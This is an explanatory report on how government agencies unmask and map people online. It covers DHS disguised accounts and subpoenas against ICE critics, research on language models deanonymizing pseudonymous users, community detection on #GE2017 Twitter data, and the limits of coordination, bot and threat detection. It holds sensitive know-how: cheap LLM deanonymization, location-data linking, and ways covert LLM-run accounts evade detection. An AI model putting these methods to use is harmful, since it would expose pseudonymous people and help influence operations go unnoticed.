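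US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within DHS, has long used disguised accounts. Its social media directive defined "masked monitoring" as using identities that do not reveal a link to the agency, for research or general awareness (CBP, 2023). The Record's *Probe reveals DHS relies on fake social media accounts to investigate targets* describes records that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, obtained by suing the department. The records show that DHS routinely used fake accounts with little oversight. Officers doing masked monitoring could watch but could not send friend requests or ask to join private groups.

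In February 2026 Klippenstein, in *ICE Masks Up in More Ways Than One*, published part of a leaked CBP document that introduces "masked engagement", which allows officers who hide their affiliation to join groups and to friend, like or follow people. They must stop short of "substantive engagement", which Klippenstein says the rules leave ill-defined. The document gives the purpose as "accessing Publicly Available Information", but that term is a poor fit for posts that an officer can read only after the author accepts a friend request from a fake identity.

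The leaked definition is good evidence that CBP permits masked engagement, but weaker evidence of how often officers use it. Klippenstein's figure of more than 6,500 agents and operatives who can use it comes from one unnamed senior official. He asked DHS when masked engagement began and what counts as substantive. The department did not say, but replied that it had used undercover powers for years to catch child molesters.

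### From an account to a person

Suppose the student with the spray cans posts under a nickname. The easiest clue to the student's identity is a detail reused elsewhere. If the same nickname appears with a phone number in an advert for a second-hand bicycle, investigators may identify the student within minutes.

Contacts are another clue. If most of the people who reply to the student attend the same college, the student probably does too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that matched accounts across two networks using only the pattern of connections. It also cites work in which the list of groups a person had joined was often enough to single them out.

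Writing style can also help identify who wrote a post. Software compares habits that writers rarely think about, such as sentence structure and how often they use small words like "but" and "of". However, a long-running series of tests of this method used collections of around 100 authors, far fewer people than use any large platform.

Purchased location data can connect an account to a phone. Researchers found that knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. If the student posts photographs of four freshly painted walls, an agency with this kind of data could look for a phone that was near all four at the right times.

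Any of these clues can point to the wrong person, and people sometimes plant false ones. In 2016 the FBI visited Elzie's parents and told them she must not attend the Republican National Convention. She told The Intercept she had never planned to go. Troll accounts using her name had claimed she would be there to stir up violence.

### Language models that identify people

Putting such clues together used to take a skilled investigator hours, which protected most people who used a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, tested whether language models remove that protection. They took accounts whose owners had publicly linked them to their real names, removed the identifying details, and checked whether a model could restore the link. In other tests, they split one person's posts into two profiles and checked whether the software could match them. They used these methods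 because, for ethical reasons, they mostly avoided unmasking real pseudonymous users.

In the test closest to an investigator's work, a model with web access received a description of each of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In the other tests, the software had to pick the right profile from a fixed pool.

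| Test | Share of people correctly matched | Share of the software's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, searched for on the open web | 67% | 90% |
| LinkedIn profiles matched to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users matched between film forums | 2.8% | 99% |
| Reddit users matched across a gap of a year | about a third | 99% |

An older statistical method scored 0.1% on the LinkedIn test. The film forums were much harder because the software could use only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. People who wrote more were easier to find. When Lermen and colleagues set the software so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3% of users with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

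The researchers also tested the model on real interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. The model appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, though the researchers judged the matches themselves. An earlier study of the same interviews had identified 6 of 24. A 2025 system called AutoProfiler inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85% to 92% accuracy, but its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to see whether those attributes led to a named person.

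These rates probably overstate what an agency would achieve against careful people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying hard to hide, and may leave more clues even after a program has removed the obvious ones. The results in the table also come from tests in which every person had a match, whereas an agency often doesn't know whether the author it wants is in its database.

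The number of wrong names depends partly on how many of the account owners are in the agency's database. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 accounts, and only 100 of the owners are in its database. If the software correctly names 50 of those, and names somebody for just 2% of the other 900, the agency gets 50 right names and 18 wrong ones. It can reduce the wrong names by setting a higher confidence threshold, but it will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could still find about 9% of the people who had one, with 90% of its answers right.

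The models used the same clues as a skilled investigator, so the main change is the lower cost. At a few dollars an account, an agency could try to identify everyone who posts in a protest group. Before, it might have identified only two or three organisers. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can prevent this, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

### Asking the platform for a name

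The platform often has better evidence than any of these methods can produce. It may hold the account's email address, its phone number and the IP addresses used to log in. These records can still fail to identify a user who gave false details and disguised the connection.

In the United States, DHS can demand records that identify who runs an account by using an administrative subpoena, which it issues without a judge's approval. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in the *New York Times* in February that Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord had received hundreds of these subpoenas in recent months. DHS wanted to know who ran accounts that criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or showed where its agents were. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the requests, according to government officials. If a company refuses, DHS has to go to court to compel it to comply.

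The government says it is protecting its officers. According to a statement in *Lawsuit* (2026), a Military.com report, one subpoena is connected to an investigation of threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and death threats against ICE officers have increased by 8,000%. That percentage means little without the starting number. But the concern has some basis, since one of the targeted accounts had posted an ICE officer's address, taken from public sources.

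Other targets are harder to describe as threats. The account Montco Community Watch posted sightings of ICE agents in a Pennsylvania county to about 10,000 followers. On 11 September 2025, DHS asked Meta who ran the account. Eight days later, Meta privately told ICE that the agency lacked the legal authority to ask, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Yet in October Meta told the account's owner that it would hand over the information unless the owner went to court within ten days. The owner went to court with the ACLU's help, and DHS withdrew the demand two days after a hearing in January.

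EFF keeps a list of known cases. When a user or a company objects, the department most often withdraws its demand. Steve Loney, an ACLU lawyer who represented several users, told Frenkel and Isaac that withdrawing let the department avoid a ruling that might stop it from issuing more demands. But T-Mobile disclosed data on a Minnesota journalist, and Google did so for an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest.

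The list is biased towards disputes, because a demand usually becomes public only when someone fights it. Former officials and experts estimate that DHS issues thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of administrative subpoenas a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* (2026). EFF's *Open Letter to Tech Companies* (2026) counts 28,622 subpoenas to Google and 14,520 to Meta in the first half of 2025, but these totals cover all senders, including civil courts. Reddit's figures are more useful because they count DHS subpoenas separately. It received 21 in the second half of 2025, three of which sought the identities of 11 users who had criticised ICE. Reddit objected to those three, and the department withdrew them. Most of the others appeared routine.

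After this resistance, the government began using grand jury subpoenas, which are secret and harder to challenge. Prosecutors usually request them without a judge's oversight. In at least two cases on EFF's list, a grand jury subpoena replaced an administrative subpoena that DHS had withdrawn. Four users sued in November 2026 over what prosecutors call "Investigation 18". Their filings point to 35 subpoenas, according to ACLU of DC's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). The four users' own cases involve Bluesky, X and Meta.

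ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that one of the four had written "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting, and that another, a college student, had sworn at ICE and the president. An officer might reasonably want to know whether the first post was a threat, but it is hard to see what danger the student posed. The government has until 14 December to reply, and Chief Judge James Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January 2027 about whether to halt the investigation.

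## How can software map the actors in an online discussion?

An agency that has collected the posts in a discussion, and perhaps identified some of the authors, may still not know which accounts matter. Actor mapping tries to identify them by analysing the links between accounts. *Detecting cyber threats through social network analysis* (Kirichenko, Radivilova and Carlsson, 2018) lists finding communities and their leaders among the typical security uses of such analysis. Much of the later research looks for groups of accounts that act together while pretending to be unconnected, which are harder to see.

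### From posts to a network

Software turns a discussion into a network by treating each account as a point and drawing a link whenever one account replies to, mentions or follows another. If the student with the spray cans replies to a friend and mentions a local artist, the network gains two links.

The map depends on what its makers choose to count as a link between people. A reply usually means that one person has just read another's post, while a follow may date from years ago. The makers can count ten replies as one link or as a link ten times as strong, and they can record who addressed whom or ignore the direction. These links don't show approval, so a voter who calls a politician a liar every day looks as close to that politician as a loyal supporter does.

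### Finding the groups

To find groups, many tools use modularity, a score for how cleanly a network divides into groups with many links inside and few between. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give the formula in a form equivalent to this:

Q = sum over all groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

L is the number of links inside a group, d is the sum of its members' link counts, and m is the number of links in the whole network. L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the group, and (d/2m)² is the share expected there if every account kept its number of links but had them with random partners. Q is the sum, over all groups, of the first share minus the second.

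Suppose six accounts form two triangles, A-B-C and D-E-F, joined by a single link between C and D. The network has seven links, three inside each triangle. In each triangle, two accounts have two links and one has three, so d is 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, and Q is 0.357. Putting all six accounts in one group would give a Q of zero, because every link would fall inside that group even if the links were placed at random.

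A large network has far too many possible divisions for a computer to try them all. Fabián and Mintal used a shortcut, the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It works like this:

1. Put every account in a group of its own.
2. Take one account and calculate how Q would change if it joined the group of each account it has a link to. Make the move that raises Q most. If no move raises Q, leave the account where it is.
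3. Do this for every account, as many times as necessary, until no single move raises Q.
4. Turn each group into a single point, add up the links between groups, and go back to step 2. Stop when nothing changes.

In the example of the triangles, Q starts at −0.173. Account A joins B because this raises Q by 0.102, while joining C would raise it by only 0.082, since C has more links and a link to it is less surprising. C then joins A and B, which raises Q by 0.163, compared with 0.051 for joining D. The other triangle forms in the same way after a few moves. Merging the two triangles would lower Q by 0.357, so the method stops with two groups.

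The method is fast enough that Blondel and colleagues divided a network of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. They also tried it on 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone company, linking people who called each other. It found 36 groups of more than 10,000 customers, and in all but one of them over 85% of members spoke the same language. The software had no information about language, so this is good evidence that the groups can correspond to something real.

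Software that maximises Q can also miss small groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe 30 groups of five accounts arranged in a ring. Within each group, every account is linked to every other, and a single link joins each group to the next. Anyone looking at a drawing would see 30 groups, but that division scores 0.876 and merging neighbouring groups into pairs scores 0.888, so the software will report 15 groups. An analyst looking for small extremist cells could therefore mistake two cells with one shared acquaintance for a single organisation. Blondel and colleagues point out that their method finds the 30 groups on its first pass, before it merges them, so an analyst who checks the intermediate results may still see them.

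A single wrong link can also change the result. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) gives an example in which one extra link between two groups, perhaps a mistake in the data, makes the best division merge them. The score, Q, hardly changes when a few links change, so group membership can be unstable even when Q is stable.

### Finding the central accounts

Eigenvector centrality ranks an account highly when it has links to other highly ranked accounts. Because each score depends on other scores, the software calculates them in rounds. It starts by giving every account a score of 1. In each round, it replaces each account's score with the sum of the scores of the accounts that account has links to, then divides all the results by the largest. It repeats this until the scores stop changing.

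Suppose accounts A, B and C form a triangle, and a fourth account, D, is linked only to A. After one round, the scores equal the link counts: 3 for A, 2 each for B and C, and 1 for D. The division turns these into 1.00, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. Further rounds also reflect how central each account's contacts are, and the scores settle at 1.00 for A, 0.85 for B and C, and 0.46 for D. D has only one contact, but because that contact is A, the most central account in the network, D scores nearly half as much as A.

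An account can therefore score well with a few prominent contacts. If the software ignores the direction of links, the account scores just as well when those contacts never reply. Someone who mentions three party leaders in every post gains as much from those links as someone whom three party leaders mention.

### The map of #GE2017

Fabián and Mintal applied both measures to the Twitter discussion that followed the announcement of the 2017 British general election. Two people independently chose #GE2017 as the most relevant of the trending hashtags. The data dated from 21 April 2017 and included 12,434 users. The Louvain method divided them into 1,250 communities, with a modularity of 0.742.

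The account of Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, had the highest eigenvector centrality, at 0.015. Momentum, a group of Corbyn's supporters, scored 0.010, Owen Jones 0.008 and the Labour MP Clive Lewis 0.004. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister, came thirteenth with 0.002, behind the mother of two from Manchester, who had 0.003. Five of the top thirteen accounts belonged to private users.

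The Manchester account's lead over May's could be anything from almost nothing to 0.002, because Fabián and Mintal rounded the scores to three decimal places. They also don't say whether the scores took account of who addressed whom. If the scores ignored this, the Manchester account may have scored well by addressing Labour politicians who never replied.

An analyst can't work out who is behind an account from the network alone. The paper describes Jones as a Labour MP, but he is a newspaper columnist. That mistake is harmless, but Jones's account is one of the best known in the discussion. An analyst studying obscure accounts in a foreign country would probably make more mistakes of this kind.

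The researchers also counted words. "Labour" appeared 1,762 times and "Tory" 1,430 times. The most frequent entry was "Rt", short for "retweet", which appeared 15,479 times, so retweets made up much of the material. Word counts don't show whether a mention is praise or abuse, and people who dislike the Conservatives often call them Tories.

Fabián and Mintal warned against inferring votes from these figures, partly because very active users produce a disproportionate share of posts. *General Election 2017* (2017), by the University of Edinburgh's Neuropolitics Research Lab, also found that pro-Labour sentiment dominated the conversation on Twitter in the month before the vote. An analysis on the website of HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, found that Labour's network sent about three times as many tweets as the Conservatives'. The Conservatives still won more votes and seats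 than Labour, but lost their majority.

### Is 0.742 a high score?

Fabián and Mintal took the modularity of 0.742 as a sign that the communities were well separated. The score is high by the usual rule of thumb, as Fortunato and Barthélemy write that a value above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real groups. But they add that a score is meaningful only when compared with that of a random network of the same size.

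Even a random network can score well, because a large network can be divided in so many ways that some division will fit whatever clumps have arisen by chance. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, give the example of 200 points with links placed at random. An arbitrary split into seven groups puts about 8 links inside each group, while the best split into seven puts about 36 inside each.

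They also give an approximate formula for the score of a random network, (1 − 2/√S) × (2/k)^(2/3), where S is the number of accounts and k is the average number of links per account. The #GE2017 data had 19,888 links, each joining two accounts, so the average account had about 3.2 links. The formula gives 0.72, just below 0.742. Similarly, McDiarmid and Skerman report that when every point in a large random network has exactly three links, the network's best score almost always lies between 0.667 and 0.790.

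Neither comparison is exact, because a few Twitter accounts have huge numbers of links. Guimerà and colleagues have another formula for such networks, which gives roughly 0.67 here. So the #GE2017 network may be somewhat more divided than expected by chance, but most of its score can be explained without political camps.

Small fragments probably account for some of the rest. With 12,434 users in 1,250 communities, the average community had only about ten members. The Louvain method only groups accounts that are connected by a chain of links, so two people who replied only to each other form their own community, as does a user with no links. There were probably a few large groups and hundreds of tiny ones, though the paper does not give the sizes. Such fragments raise the modularity score. A network made up only of fifty separate pairs of users would score 0.98.

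Labour and Conservative supporters may well have formed real camps in this discussion, but the score isn't enough to show that they did. A better test would be to shuffle the links many times while keeping each user's number of links the same, run the Louvain method on each shuffled version, and count how often the score reached 0.742. Reading a sample of posts from the largest groups would also help.

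### Detecting accounts that act together

Replies and follows are a poor guide to secret cooperation, because twenty accounts run from one office do not need to interact. Researchers looking for coordinated accounts therefore build a different network, which links two accounts if they did the same thing.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out the general procedure in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. The analyst first guesses what a covert group would do, such as spread the same web addresses, and then lists the addresses each account shared. The software links accounts with similar lists and discards the weaker links. The analyst then reads what the accounts in the remaining clusters have posted.

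Rare items count for more than popular ones. A common method gives each item a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. In a discussion among 10,000 accounts, a web address shared by only two accounts has a weight of 8.5, and one shared by 5,000 accounts has a weight of 1.1.

Timing can also suggest that accounts are connected. Many people may share the same article, but unconnected people are unlikely to do so repeatedly within seconds of each other. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search for propaganda against the White Helmets, a volunteer group in the Syrian civil war, that linked accounts if they retweeted a post within ten seconds of its appearance. Accounts can easily evade a fixed limit like this by waiting eleven seconds. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025),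 in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, instead give a shared action gradually less weight as the time gap grows, and add up repeated actions. They also analyse hashtags, links and replies separately, because a covert group that coordinates through one kind of action can hide this behind a mass of random activity in another.

Some patterns are hard to explain innocently, such as accounts passing user names between them. Pacheco and colleagues looked for this on Twitter and found six accounts sharing seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts appeared to be collecting political donations from both sides. Among posts about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the same general method found 315 accounts in three clusters that kept posting the same pictures. One cluster supported the protesters and two opposed them. The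 method could not show whether a government, or anyone at all, was running any of them.

### Comparing with chance

Two busy accounts will post many of the same items even if their owners have never heard of each other. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, measured how much overlap to expect by chance. They shuffled the record of who posted what, keeping each account's level of activity and each item's popularity the same, so that any remaining overlap was accidental. They then counted how often a pair of accounts was at least as similar in the shuffled data as in the real data.

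The correction makes a large difference. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would produce this less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair. A tool with a fixed similarity threshold would have treated both pairs alike.

Comparison with ordinary users can also overturn a published result. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported deliberate cooperation among the covert campaigns of thirteen states, including Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) tested claims of this kind and no longer found statistical evidence of cooperation between states once it included ordinary accounts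 for comparison.

### How often coordination detection fails

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine influence operations that a platform had already identified. The software ranked accounts from most to least suspicious. The last column of the table gives the chance that it ranked a random account from the operation above a random ordinary one; guessing would give 0.5.

| Operation | Operation accounts ranked | Ordinary accounts ranked | Ranking score |
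|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 |

The average is about 0.75, but an agency would not know whether a new operation resembled Venezuela 1 or Iran 6. In the Iran 6 data, the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the operation did. Ranking accounts by eigenvector centrality in the network of suspicious pairs lowered the Iran 6 score to 0.22, though it did slightly better than the main method on Cuba.

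The test was also easier than real monitoring. Silva and colleagues ranked only accounts that were active enough to judge. This kept about half of the operations' accounts but fewer than 4% of the ordinary ones, so roughly half the accounts in the test belonged to an operation. In a national discussion the share would normally be far smaller, and the same method would produce many more false alarms for each account it correctly found.

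Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied 26 known operations, focusing on timing. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when software finds most of an operation and flags few other accounts. Their new method's best median score was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. Across all seven types of action, the new method's best median was 0.40, even though the researchers had told the software how many operation accounts to look for, which an agency would not know.

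When the researchers pooled the seven types of action, the results got worse. Typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts the software picked out belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. The rest were mostly ordinary users who happened to form a tighter group than the operation's accounts did.

Defining chance is a matter of judgement. A simple version assumes that people post at random times throughout the period, so anyone who reacts quickly to breaking news looks suspicious. A stricter version allows for each item's burst of popularity. People reacting to the same news then no longer look suspicious, but an operation that created the burst can also escape suspicion. Iannucci and colleagues looked at each type of action in each operation separately. They found that 84% of these cases looked easy to detect under the simple version, but only 36% did under the stricter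 one.

Software of this kind will also nearly always find a dense cluster of accounts. Iannucci and colleagues calculated that in ten cases, under one definition of chance, the signal was too weak for any method to detect the operation reliably. The software still returned an unusually dense cluster in all ten, and the main method never identified the operation better than guessing would. They conclude that a dense cluster "is not evidence of coordination", but an official who sees one may still take it as such.

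Small groups are harder to find. The researchers base the strength of a signal on the probability that the timing of a pair of accounts arose by chance. The more closely two accounts act in step, the lower that probability and the stronger the signal. By one of their formulas, a fast method can detect a group of k accounts among n if the average signal exceeds √n/(k − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average signal above 1, which corresponds to a typical chance probability of about 13% for each pair. A group of 11 needs an average signal above 10, or a typical probability of about 1 in 60,000. Checking every possible group of 11 would detect much weaker signals, but there are too many groups for any computer to check. Coordination detection is therefore better suited to finding a large propaganda operation than a handful of people planning something.

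All these results come from operations that somebody had already caught. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) says such methods are hard to check because reliable labels are lacking. The labels that exist may also over-represent careless operations. Iannucci and colleagues suspect this because their simplest tests worked best, which suggests that the accounts in these operations made little effort to blend in. A careful operation would be harder to find and so less likely to be in the data.

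### Accounts run by language models

A bot is an account run by software. Detecting bots is different from detecting coordination, since one person can run a bot without working with anyone else, and paid staff can run a covert campaign by hand. Pacheco and colleagues used a program to estimate how automated the accounts in three of their case studies were. In two of the three, it rated most of the coordinated accounts as human.

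Older bots were often easy to detect because they posted the same sentence hundreds of times. With a language model, an operator can have each account make the same point in different words, answer the people who reply to it, and keep its own interests and habits. The varied wording defeats tools that look for identical text. The operator can also have the accounts post at irregular times, which weakens tools that look for posts made within seconds of each other.

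Pacheco and colleagues expected this in 2020, when the models were much cruder. They reasoned that reworded posts would still carry the same hashtags, because the campaign wanted to reach people who follow those hashtags, so they looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order. The idea still works in some cases, because accounts that exist to promote an article have to link to it sooner or later, and accounts that exist to harass a journalist have to address that journalist. But a campaign that only wants to make an opinion look popular may not need any shared link, hashtag or target, which would leave these methods little to match.

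*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) instead compares accounts by how much their actions and content change over time. Its tests include state influence operations and a collection of AI-run accounts called fox8. The method could catch accounts whose posts look unrelated, although an operator who knew about it could also vary how much each account changes.

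Measured error rates for detecting AI-run accounts differ widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published from 2019 to 2024. Some studies reported detecting bots with more than 98% accuracy under controlled conditions, while others found that up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show the range an agency should expect. They also predate the models of 2025 and 2026, which write much more convincingly.

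Even a detector with the better figure would mislabel many people as bots. If 5% of the 12,434 accounts in the #GE2017 data had been bots, a detector that classified 98% of the bots and 98% of the people correctly would have caught about 609 of the 622 bots and mislabelled about 236 people.

Operators also need fewer resources than defenders. Xiong and colleagues note that an attacker can produce new variations with little effort and test which ones get through, while the defender has to verify each suspicion and loses users' trust with every false alarm. Defenders have language models too, and can use them to read thousands of accounts for signs of a common script. But most of the known operations that researchers use for testing predate language models, so there is little public evidence of how well this works against a current campaign.

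### When a grassroots campaign looks coordinated

Ordinary political campaigning is coordinated. Organisers choose a hashtag, write a sample post and ask everyone to publish it at the same time, because simultaneous posts attract more attention than posts spread over time. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that social movements do this openly and with benign intent, and that the share buttons on news websites also lead unconnected people to post identical messages.

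Researchers searched tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections for accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. On one day in October, the largest cluster had 404 accounts. They were posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent President Trump a tweet whenever someone died from gun violence. The search correctly found accounts that acted together, but it could not show whether their owners were hiding anything.

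Suppose a tenants' association emails 150 members at seven in the evening with a draft post, a hashtag and a link to a petition about rents. By ten past seven, 90 have posted it. Few other accounts share the link, the wording is nearly identical, and the posts are seconds apart. Most of these tenants rarely post about politics, so their usual habits don't explain the burst. If a contractor working for a foreign government ran 90 fake accounts with the same instructions, the public record could look the same.

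Coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires coordination and concealment, and these methods measure only the coordination. Someone has to find out who controls the accounts to establish concealment. The platform's login records may show 90 phones in 90 homes, or three computers in one office. If the agency requests those records and the accounts belong to 90 different people, it obtains the names of 90 people who only complained about their rent. The platform could instead check the records and report only whether the accounts appear to belong to different people.

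## How reliably can software pick out a dangerous person from what they post?

Mapping a discussion shows an agency who talks to whom, but to find an attacker it also has to judge what people write. Most published tests measure only how well software labels text, and even a correctly labelled post may reveal little about whether its author is dangerous.

Studies of this software usually report its sensitivity (the share of real threats it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). An agency also needs to know its precision (the share of flagged cases that are real threats). Precision depends on how common threats are in the population searched, so software that is useful in one setting can be nearly useless in another.

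### Word lists and sentiment scores

The simplest method flags any post that contains a word on a list. If the list includes "kill", the software rightly flags a post such as "I'm going to kill everyone at the town hall on Monday", but it also flags the harmless "This exam is going to kill me".

Sentiment scoring gives each word a value, perhaps −3 for "hate" and +3 for "lovely", and adds up the values in a post. "I hate this council and everyone in it" correctly gets a negative score. But the method fails on irony, and scores "Lovely speech, minister, I love being poor" as positive. Even a perfectly accurate score would be a weak guide to danger, because most angry people are not dangerous and somebody who has already decided to attack may write calmly.

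In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested a word list on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some were harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. In English, the list flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the hateful ones, which is slightly worse than random guessing. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so the list would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary posts. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds detection systems, though they did not test its product.

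### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from posts that people have already labelled as threatening or harmless. An encoder first turns each post into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program, often a support vector machine, then finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. The classifier labels a new post according to which side of the boundary it falls on.

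A classifier trained on example posts can recognise a threat that contains no word on a keyword list. "Someone should put the whole council in the ground" is close in meaning to an explicit death threat, so a good classifier flags it. But the song lyric "I shot the sheriff" is close in meaning to a confession, so the classifier will probably flag that too unless its training examples included lyrics. Quotations cause the same problem, because a journalist who reports a threat writes nearly the same words as the person who made it.

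### The QinetiQ study

Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, proposed a system that would follow a person's statements over time and alert an analyst when that person seemed likely to become involved in terrorism. They work for QinetiQ, a British defence company, and the UK's Defence and Security Accelerator funded the project. The paper appeared in September 2025, but its copyright notice is from 2020–2021 and its methods date from that period.

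The team took 839 quotations from Wikiquote, a public collection. The 48 speakers were Islamist and far-right terrorists and extremists, British and EU politicians, and Islamic campaigners against violence. The researchers included the campaigners so that the software would not learn to treat any talk of Islam as a warning sign. Three raters, who did not know who had said what, labelled 681 quotations centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist. "Extremist" meant vocal opposition to fundamental values such as democracy, and "terrorist" included a willingness to kill or harm civilians.

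An encoder turned each quotation into 512 numbers, and a support vector machine learned to predict the quotation's label from them. Lane and colleagues tested the software on each tenth of the quotations after training it on the other nine tenths. It detected 97% of the terrorist quotations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. In a separate test without the terrorist quotations, it detected 81% of the extremist ones. When it had to choose among all three labels, it recognised only 47% of the extremist quotations and labelled another 43% terrorist.

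The 97% figure comes from 28 terrorist quotations, of which the software missed about one. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The software also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 811 quotations, or about 41, so even in this collection, most of the quotations it flagged as terrorist were not.

Terrorist quotations were rare, so Lane and colleagues up-sampled them, repeating them until they matched the number of centrist ones, which works out at about 24 copies of each. If they did this before dividing the data, the same quotations would almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, and the software could score well by memorising them. Lane and colleagues report that the two sets did not overlap, but not whether they divided the data before up-sampling. However, they describe up-sampling only for an earlier round of experiments,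 which counted words and word pairs. In that round the software often mistook terrorist quotations for centrist ones, which would be surprising if it had memorised them. The 97% comes from the later round, which used sentence vectors, so up-sampling probably does not explain it.

A more serious problem is that the researchers split the data into training and test sets by quotation rather than by person. By their own classification, only about five of the 48 speakers were terrorists. The software was therefore trained on some of a terrorist's statements and tested on others, so it may partly have learned to recognise how Osama bin Laden talks. The words most typical of the terrorist quotations referred to the twin towers and other targets of attacks. Software that detects people talking about famous past attacks would do well on this test but might be no use for finding future attackers.

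The study used politicians to represent the general public, but politicians mostly speak in complete sentences about policy, while the public posts jokes, insults and lyrics. Swear words were among the terms most typical of the extremist quotations, so a classifier trained on this data might well mislabel many football fans as extremists. Three people from one team labelled the quotations by their words alone, so at best the software reproduces their opinion of a quotation. The study did not test whether the software could predict violence.

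To track a person over time, Lane and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a method that engineers developed for sensor data. They treated each quotation as a noisy measurement of the speaker's state of mind. The filter predicts the next measurement, compares that prediction with the actual measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual measurement. Averaging over many statements makes sense because only a quarter of the terrorists' quotations in the data were themselves terrorist.

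The paper demonstrates the tracker only on bin Laden. The tracker placed his early quotations in the extremist region, moved him towards terrorism for a period after 2001, and later moved him part of the way back. An alert based on that shift would probably have come after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The software had also been trained on his quotations, so the demonstration illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it can identify a dangerous person who wasn't in the training data.

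### Measuring how far a person merges with a group

Other researchers look for a psychological trait that may contribute to violence. This trait, identity fusion, is a feeling of oneness with a group, leader or cause, and psychologists have linked it to a willingness to fight or die for the group. *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) reports a test of software that estimates fusion from a person's writing. CulturePulse, a Bratislava company co-founded by Lane and Shults, funded the work, and Wright is an intern there.

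The software from *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (Wright, An and Ahn, 2025) hides the words for the group in a text and uses a language model to calculate how well "I" or "me" would fit the gaps. It then hides "I" and "me" and calculates how well words for the group would fit. If the two results are a and b, the combined score is 2ab/(a + b), which is high only when both are high. Results of 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.4, while 0.7 and 0.1 give 0.175. The software also measures how well family words such as "brother" would fit in place of the group. Another program combines these scores with other features of the text.

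Wright, Lane and Shults compared the software's estimates with questionnaires in which people had rated statements such as "I am one with my group". In one set of data, people in Britain and Singapore had written about a religious conversion or a renewal of faith. Removing the shortest answers left between 21 and 58 people, depending on the cut-off. The rank correlation was between 0.31 and 0.55, where 1 would mean that the software ranked everyone in the same order as the questionnaire and 0 would mean no relationship. For interviews with 33 churchgoers in Singapore, the correlation was 0.37. The software seems to detect something real, but it is too imprecise to be much use for judging one person.

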